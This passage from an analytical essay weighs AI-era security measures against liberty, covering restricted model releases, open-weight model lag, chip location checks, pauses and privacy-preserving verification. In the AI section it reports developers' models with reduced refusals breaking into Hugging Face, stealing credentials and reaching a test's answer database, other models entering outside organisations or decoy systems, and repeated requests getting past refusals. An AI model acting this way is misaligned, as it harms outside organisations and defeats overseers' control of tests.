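Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain open-source software, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and some patches may have gone uncounted because nobody announced them. But maintainers are often volunteers, and several told Anthropic they were overloaded. Some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

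By contrast, companies using the publicly available Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Those flaws may have been less serious or easier to fix, but the difference still suggests that having paid staff to make repairs mattered at least as much as having the restricted model.

It is fairly clear that the partners fixed some flaws before the public could use Mythos to find them, but less clear that restricting the model was better than releasing it. A public release would have put more people to work on repairs, but it would also have given attackers the model while most of the flaws had no patch. Repairs went slowly, so Anthropic was probably right to wait.

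### How long a head start lasts

AISI measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which only their developers can run or distribute. One set of tests had 70 short tasks, the hardest of which normally require about ten years' experience. Another test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. That range understates V4-Pro's lag, because V4-Pro did worse on the network than a seven-month-old model that was not among the leaders even when new.

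Suppose defenders find a flaw on the first day of their head start and report it at once. The table shows how long users then have to install the patch before an open-weight model could find the same flaw.

| Time taken to write the patch | Time left with a 4-month head start | Time left with a 7-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks, Anthropic's average for serious flaws | 3½ months | 6½ months |
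| 90 days, the usual limit before publication | 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months | none | 1 month |

This is enough for a browser or a large cloud service. But the two-week average may be too low if it covers only flaws that have already been fixed. In May, 455 of the reported flaws still had no known patch, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827. Maintainers would have to fix about 180 to 320 flaws a month to clear both groups in four to seven months.

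Users must then install the patches, and the slow removal of export-grade encryption suggests that some users will take years. Attackers can also compare the old code with the new to see what the patch repaired. The owner of an old control system that can't accept updates has to disconnect or replace it, which depends more on money and engineers than on a better AI model.

The lag could also change. If it held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026, but AISI warned that its results do not predict how soon open models will match such a large advance. In a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 helped with offensive operations without refusing.

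Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The head start may therefore be longer than Kapoor and Narayanan assume, but organisations never given access cannot use it to search their own code.

### Defenders whom the filters stopped

The filters that blocked Hugging Face's investigators in July 2026 were a different kind of restriction, one on models already on sale. The main evidence for the refusals is Hugging Face's own disclosure, which Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, and other reporters relayed. However, the company had little reason to invent the account.

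OpenAI had started its trusted access programme, with automated identity checks, in February, and Anthropic had a verification programme by May. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Diana Kelley, head of security at the software company Noma, said no leading AI provider offered a verified route for people responding to a break-in. Her claim is too strong, but a company that discovers an intruder needs help within hours, and neither programme had reached Hugging Face in time.

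SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to plan for such refusals. Hugging Face recommends that they keep a capable model ready on their own computers, which also stops passwords and attack data from leaving the organisation. This favours open-weight models, which gave the defenders an alternative when their first supplier refused. But attackers can use the same models, and AISI found that repeating a request was usually enough to overcome V4-Pro's occasional refusals.

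Stricter filters may make verified access more important. In tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level*. The article adds that the protections may occasionally interrupt legitimate work. Verified access could spare users who have passed an identity check some of those interruptions without weakening the filter for everyone else.

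### Intrusions by the developers' own models

The intruder at Hugging Face turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. OpenAI said it had reduced the models' refusals to test their hacking ability. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands, collected passwords and other credentials, and reached a database that held the answers to the test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

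These incidents weaken the assumption that a dangerous model is safe as long as only its developer has it. The anthrax letters of 2001, probably the work of an insider, raised the same problem. In both cases, restrictions aimed at outsiders did not stop people with authorised access from creating the danger.

The incidents do not show that OpenAI should have published the models, because once the weights were public, anyone could have reduced the refusals and run the models that way on purpose, and nobody could have switched off every copy. The incidents better support isolating test systems from the internet and letting outside inspectors check the isolation. Those measures would reduce the risk whichever side is right about wider access.

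### Tracking chips

Smugglers get around the American limits on chip exports. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Smugglers typically buy the chips legally through a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them on. The agency that enforces the limits has too few staff to follow all the chips.

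Location verification would let a seller check where a chip is by timing a signal.

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message.
2. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity.
3. The server measures the time between sending the message and receiving the reply.

If a signal travels at speed v and takes time t to reach the chip and return, the chip can be no further away than vt/2. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server there, so it could not pass for a chip in Kuala Lumpur. Using several servers can narrow the location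 to within tens or hundreds of kilometres.

A remote off-switch goes much further than tracking, because it would make smuggled chips useless instead of only revealing where they were. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes chips that shut down when they cross a forbidden border, or that stop working unless they are regularly reauthorised. But anyone who stole the authorising keys might be able to stop thousands of computers at once, and an error at the authorising company could do the same.

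Nvidia objected to this in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a built-in back door or off-switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He did not object to tracking software that customers choose to use. Nvidia also had sales at stake, because Chinese regulators had questioned it days earlier about alleged back doors in one of its chips.

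Supporters of location checks reply that the checks need no back door. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told Transformer that modern chips can already prove their identity, and engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. A server that only times a chip's replies cannot control the chip. Reber's argument is therefore strong against off-switches but weak against location checks, as long as the law keeps the two separate.

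Location checks carry their own risks, because a saboteur could use a list of chip locations to choose targets. Salt Typhoon's theft of wiretap records showed that spies will go after sensitive lists. The list would add little for large data centres, which satellites can already find. The checks also have gaps. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, leaving the seller to guess why it has stopped responding. And a Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre would pass every location check, because the chips are where they should be.

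Congress has come close to passing the Chip Security Act, but accounts differ on what it requires. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* then reported that it did not force manufacturers to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and that existing security practices could count as compliance. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill's supporters said it did require location verification. In December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) also described location trackers on some chips as part of the proposals.

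By November, senators had added the bill to their version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the bill in the final version. Congress had not yet passed that version, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Commerce Department would still have to write detailed rules, which would probably determine how much tracking the law requires.

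Another bill would pursue smugglers without changing the chips, so it would give hackers nothing new to attack in a data centre. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the bill, which passed the Senate in May 2026 and would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their reports. But rewards only work if somebody knows about the crime and is willing to report it, so they would complement location checks more than replace them.

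### Pausing when rivals continue

The most ambitious proposals of 2026 were to slow AI development itself. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the speed of progress and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported.

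Max More's objection to relinquishment applies if only some companies pause. The others catch up, and the most capable models end up with the people who worry least about them. Hendrycks and his co-authors extend this argument to governments, whose armed forces want the hacking abilities that a pause is meant to prevent. Without a way to check on rivals, each government would suspect the others of continuing in secret and would secretly continue too.

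The longer a pause lasts, the more it favours careless developers. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. That is 7 to 12 per cent of AISI's estimate of the lead closed models have over open ones in hacking. If every leading company stopped for a year and their followers continued at their present pace, the followers would end the year five to eight months ahead. This probably overstates the effect, because followers learn from the leaders' published research and model outputs, and would advance more slowly without them.

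A short pause can be worth this small loss if developers use it to make their systems safer. OpenAI spent its two weeks strengthening isolation, network controls and monitoring. In later tests, Astra kept to its assigned task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to enter decoy systems in 56 per cent of comparable runs. OpenAI ran these tests itself on two different models, so the results can't show how much the pause contributed.

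A long pause would require agreement among rivals and a way to verify their compliance. *Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary moratorium because it would lack such verification, but suggests methods that might be developed, including chip records, tamper-evident cameras in data centres and AI inspectors that report only whether a site is complying. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so location checks designed to catch smugglers could also help governments find a forbidden project. These checks could not show what the chips were computing, and they would miss any chips that China makes for itself.

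## Security against liberty: whether there is a trade-off

A measure that makes a society easier to harm can reduce liberty and security together, so the two do not always trade off. People who defend a wiretap law or a population register usually admit that it takes away some liberty, but argue that the added security justifies the loss. The constitutional scholar Philip Bobbitt, whom Brookings' *Against a Crude Balance* quotes, describes the belief behind this argument as virtually universal. People imagine a needle that swings towards the state's power in an emergency and back towards the people's liberty in quiet times.

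### The case for deferring to governments

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule gave the strongest defence of the view that security and liberty trade off in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They draw a curve with liberty on the horizontal axis and security on the vertical one. Blackman (2011), in *The Social Cost Frontier*, compares it to the guns-and-butter curve of introductory economics. A government on the curve can increase one good only by giving up some of the other. When the threat grows, the curve moves, and a sensible government gives up liberty until the next gain in security is no longer worth the loss. When the threat fades, it restores liberty.

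Posner and Vermeule conclude that courts should almost never overrule security policy in an emergency. In passages from their book that appear in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), they argue that judges should accept any measure with a rational basis, because judges have limited information and expertise and there is no reason to expect them to choose better than the government. They claim only that governments perform no worse in emergencies than usual and that judges can't improve matters, not that governments avoid mistakes.

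Posner and Vermeule also answer three common objections. The first is that officials panic after an attack, to which they reply that fear can overcome inertia, and that judges panic too. The second is that a majority will protect itself at a minority's expense, but they think a majority might equally supply too much liberty. The third is that governments take powers in emergencies and never give them back, but Posner and Vermeule find no evidence of this "ratchet" in American history.

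The argument depends on real governments seeking the welfare of the whole population and being as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as to restrict it at the start. Opinio Juris' *Is the Empirical Irrelevant?* (2007) objects that somebody has to check whether this is true, and doubts that it was true of George W. Bush's administration.

In their *Online Symposium* post (2007), Posner and Vermeule predicted that the government would go on spying, detaining suspects and using coercive interrogation indefinitely, even under a Democratic president. But Barack Obama banned coercive interrogation two days after taking office in 2009, and in 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. These reversals contradict part of the prediction but support the claim that governments can give powers back. Writing in *Trading liberty for security* on the fifteenth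 anniversary of the September 2001 attacks, Vermeule judged that the country had given up some liberty for greater gains in security.

The telephone programme is hard to reconcile with that judgement. For years the NSA had collected records of who called whom, and the public learned of it only through Edward Snowden's leak in 2013. The following year, a federal oversight board reported that it could identify no threat to the United States against which the programme had made a concrete difference. If the board was right, the government had restricted liberty for almost no gain in security. Voters couldn't object before the leak because they didn't know about the programme. Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance*, makes the general point that the executive's control over secrets can prevent people from judging its actions even afterwards. However, a special court that knew about the programme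 had repeatedly approved it, which supports Posner and Vermeule's doubts about judges.

### Whose liberty and whose security

In *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised the whole idea of balancing liberty against security. One of his objections is that the liberty of some people is often weighed against the security of others. Zedner (2014), in *Terrorizing Criminal Law*, quotes a passage in which Waldron compares the choice to weighing the interests of a dissident or a minority against those of the whole community.

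After September 2001, for example, the British Parliament let the government detain without trial foreign terrorism suspects it could not deport, while British suspects stayed free. In 2004, the country's highest court ruled that this was disproportionate and discriminatory. Parliament then replaced detention with control orders, which could impose curfews and electronic tags on citizens as well as foreigners. Posner and Vermeule's reply about majorities is weak here, because the detainees were foreigners with little influence over any election. The ruling made the policy fairer, but nobody can say whether it changed the risk of an attack.

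Even the choice of which danger to fight can favour some people over others. In *How does a country balance its national security with civil liberties*, McCabe (2022) wonders how much his view of terrorism reflects the fact that he is more likely to board a plane than to walk through a violent part of Chicago.

People may also give up liberty without becoming safer. Waldron wanted evidence that a particular restriction reduces a particular risk, and according to Sagar, he suspected that much of the popular pressure for restrictions is symbolic. In the year to March 2010, British police used a counter-terrorism power to search about 100,000 people without having to suspect them of anything, and arrested none of them for terrorism. The searches might have deterred somebody, which arrest figures can't show. Police use of the power fell by 90 per cent after the European Court of Human Rights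 ruled against it, according to a newspaper report that Zedner cites. She also notes that seven people absconded while under control orders.

Finally, a stronger state is itself a danger. Waldron cites John Locke, who thought it foolish to guard against polecats and foxes by submitting to lions. In *Safety and Security*, Waldron adds that national security concerns the power of the state, which may or may not make ordinary citizens safer. In July 2005, London police hunting for bombers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician with no connection to them. His death does not count as a loss of security if "security" means only protection from terrorists.

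Meisels (2005), in *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, replies to Waldron that personal safety is a prerequisite of liberty, so the two can't be balanced against each other. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, admits that his earlier article did not explicitly address this possibility. Meisels's point is persuasive about a civil war, when people dare not leave home, but less persuasive about a country where the risk of terrorism is already small, because people there can use their rights without that risk being reduced slightly further.

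### When there is nothing to trade

A measure involves a trade-off only if it reduces liberty and increases security. If a restriction's net effect on security (H₀ − H₁) is negative, it reduces both, and a government can reject it without deciding how much it values either. The American encryption limits may have been such a measure, although outsiders can't tell how valuable the intelligence was.

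Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, answers that such cases are consistent with his thesis. If a policy is below the curve, a government can increase both security and liberty, and the trade-off begins only when it has made all such improvements. This is logically correct, but it means no one can tell from the curve whether a particular law involves a trade-off.

The case for deference then also requires that governments have few ways left to increase liberty or security without reducing the other. According to the Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference*, Posner and Vermeule doubt that American government has any such "slack". The earlier cases suggest that slack is common. The Dutch register did not have to include religion, Vodafone Greece had no use for a copying function that nobody supervised, and the American army could have encrypted the fingerprints on its scanners. Fixing any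 of these problems would hardly have reduced security.

The curve also leaves out time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a register saves 20 lives a year through better health care, but a hostile government that captured it would use it to kill 5,000 people. The register is worth having only if the chance of capture is below 0.4 per cent a year (20 ÷ 5,000). Even at that rate, the chance that nobody captures it in 50 years is 82 per cent (0.996⁵⁰), so most of the officials who run it would see only the benefit.

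### Letting citizens watch the government

David Brin, a scientist and novelist, argued in his book *The Transparent Society* that surveillance should be mutual, so that citizens can watch the government as closely as it watches them. His *In Defense of a Transparent Society* compares this to a restaurant, where diners who can see the whole room will catch anyone who leans over to eavesdrop. If paper screens separated the tables, an eavesdropper could listen unseen.

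In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), the security specialist Bruce Schneier replies that the same information is worth more to someone who already has power. He gives the example of a police officer who asks for identification. The officer can search databases for the name or put it on a watch list, but the citizen gains no comparable power from seeing the officer's card. Schneier suggests thinking of existing power as an exponent. If both sides' information doubles, its value doubles for someone with an exponent of 1 but grows eightfold for someone with an exponent of 3. The exponent is a metaphor, but it illustrates how equal disclosure can widen a gap in power.

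Schneier therefore wants openness for officials and privacy for everyone else. He describes a 17-year-old murder suspect, Erik Crespo, who secretly recorded his interrogation on a music player. The recording contradicted the detective, who had denied under oath that he questioned Crespo. Prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges. Brin welcomes such recordings but asks who would decide which people are powerful enough to be watched, since the powerful would probably write the definition. He would rather divide the powerful, so that regulators, companies, unions and campaign groups expose one another.

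Crespo's recording helped him because a court could act on it. The Jews of Amsterdam would have gained little from reading the German files, since no court would have stopped the deportations. Mutual transparency also conflicts with the purpose of much surveillance, because telling people that the police are watching them puts them on guard.

### Checks that reveal only a yes or a no

A more technical approach limits what the watcher can learn. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines structured transparency as enforcing rules set in advance about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents. A driver's licence is a worse design because a doorman who only needs to check a customer's age also sees everything else on the card.

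Trask and colleagues identify three obstacles. Anyone who receives information can copy it. A useful fact often comes bundled with private ones. And an auditor has to see the data to look for misuse, so somebody must watch the auditor. Cryptography can help with bundling and auditing by letting computers process data they can't read, but it can't make people forget what they have learned.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a physical system designed to let an inspector confirm that a country is dismantling real nuclear warheads without seeing their design (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016). It uses detectors in which neutrons leave bubbles that people can count.

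1. The two sides agree on a final count, such as 1,200 bubbles in every detector.
2. The owner prepares the detectors in private. If a genuine warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 500 bubbles at one position, the owner puts 700 there beforehand.
3. The owner supplies one set of detectors for each object, including a reference warhead that the inspector already trusts. The inspector decides at random which set to use with which object.
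4. A neutron beam passes through each object and adds its bubbles.
5. If the object matches the reference, every detector shows about 1,200 bubbles, exactly as if nothing had been in the way. The inspector learns that the object is genuine and nothing else.

A fake that let through enough neutrons for 650 bubbles would leave 1,350 at that position. The random choice stops the owner from preparing special detectors for the fakes. Suppose nine of ten objects are fake and a test has a 10 per cent chance of missing a mismatch. There is a 10 per cent chance that the inspector happens to give the reference warhead its proper set, in which case the owner escapes. The test misses the mismatch in a tenth of the remaining 90 per cent of cases, so the owner's total chance of escaping is 19 per cent. Repeating the test lowers that chance. Philippe and colleagues tried the method on blocks of aluminium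 and steel, not warheads. A failed test does reveal something about the object, which gives the owner another reason not to cheat.

Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, apply a similar idea to companies that make DNA to order. Their system, SecureDNA, scrambles both the customer's order and a list of dangerous sequences, so that a computer can compare them without reading either. The designers split the scrambling key among several servers to avoid a single point of failure. In a version with five servers, a thief would have to break into three before the key next changed.

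The team screened 67 million base pairs of real orders. More than 99 per cent of the sequences passed, and the team found no random false alarms. But a match also indicates which hazard the order resembles, and a company can avoid the check by not joining. The claims about the system's security also come from its own designers.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) considers whether surveillance on the scale of Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon could be compatible with freedom. He proposes the goal of "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect preparations for a catastrophe while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provably" he means very strong safeguards, with mathematical proof where possible. He sees plenty of room for improvement, because most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight or competition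 and seldom share work with organisations that have different motives. He doesn't offer a design, and he suspects there are better responses to Bostrom's problem.

The greatest difficulty is specifying what to look for. An inspector can compare one warhead with another, and a computer can compare DNA with a list, but nobody can describe in advance how someone would prepare an unknown weapon. A yes-or-no answer can also be enough for a persecutor. An official in occupied Amsterdam needed to know only whether each resident was Jewish. Trask and colleagues accept that their tools are morally neutral and that one must ask for whom a flow of information is ideal. Secrecy can also make abuse harder to notice. SecureDNA's designers intend nobody to see the full list of hazards, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether someone had added a sequence that doesn't belong.

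### Building defences instead

If people had better defences, governments would have less reason to watch them. Bostrom's 2002 principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This can help even if people eventually invent every possible technology, because a vaccine is worth more before an outbreak than after it. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom advises against work on laser enrichment of uranium and on biological weapons, and says researchers should think twice before improving DNA synthesis machines. He wants faster progress on monitoring outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes.

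Tabarrok's objection to imprecise regulation applies here too, because many technologies are both dangerous and protective. Scientists use DNA synthesis to develop vaccines and to rebuild viruses. Bostrom cites David Collingridge's 1980 observation that a technology's effects are hard to foresee while the technology is easy to change, and that it is hard to change once its effects are clear. Slowing a technology is still a restriction, so it can stop defensive work, as the American order on pathogens apparently did with tuberculosis studies in 2025.

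Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, puts more emphasis on speeding up defence, an approach he named defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in November 2023. He favours defences such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software, which work without a central authority deciding who is dangerous. An air filter gives a government no power over anyone and works against natural germs as well as engineered ones. It adds to resilience in Wildavsky's sense, because nobody has to predict the next germ for it to work.

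The main obstacle to protective technology is paying for it. Suppose a shopkeeper can filter the air for £1,000 a year, and the filter saves her £100 in sick leave and her customers £2,000 in illness. Society gains, but she loses £900, so she won't buy it. Nielsen says neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved this problem of aligning the market with protective technology. He supports work on new ways to finance such goods, and considers taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, including an "AI danger tax". But taxing future harm would require predicting it, which is the difficulty Collingridge described.

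Some defences will also come too late. To allow for this, Buterin discussed in January 2025 a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. Large AI chips would need regular approval from several international bodies to keep running. Like other off-switches, this would create a central point of attack, which the rest of d/acc is meant to avoid.

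### When a mistake can be undone

If nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, one reasonable rule is to prefer the mistake that people can correct. A laboratory that delays publishing a virus's genome can publish it later if the virus proves harmless, but it can't recall the genome after publication. The same is true of an AI model's weights.

The rule works only if people use the delay to learn something and then end the delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new technology would save 200 lives a year if it is safe, but has a 1 per cent chance of killing 100,000 people. A year of tests would have a 50 per cent chance of revealing any such danger. Waiting for the tests would lead to about 200 deaths that the technology could have prevented, but would avoid an expected 500 (0.01 × 0.5 × 100,000), so the government should wait.

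Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that the government never lifts the ban, and that the technology would have saved lives for another 25 years. Waiting then leads to about 690 deaths and prevents about 550, so this small chance of a permanent ban reverses the answer, and the government should allow the technology at once.

Restraint is often harder to undo than its supporters expect. Germany can't quickly replace the reactors it closed, scientists who leave a field take their skills with them, and a treatment that arrives late can't help the patients who died waiting for it. Expiry dates help, but legislators can extend them. Congress set the legal power behind the telephone programme to expire at the end of 2005, but repeatedly renewed it before letting it lapse in 2020.

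Building a surveillance system is often a harder mistake to correct than not building one. Officials copy files, so the data may remain after the system is shut down, and a ruler who knows enough about his opponents may be able to prevent the election that would remove him. A society that decides against surveillance can still build the system later, provided there is some warning of the danger. Narrow measures, such as laboratory inspections, are easier to reverse.

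Not having the system in time would be a permanent mistake if Bostrom is right that a black ball might come without warning. But building it may also be a permanent mistake, if Caplan is right that a world government could become a tyranny lasting a thousand years. A preference for reversible mistakes therefore can't settle the disagreement. People would have to judge how likely each disaster is, and there is no reliable estimate of either.
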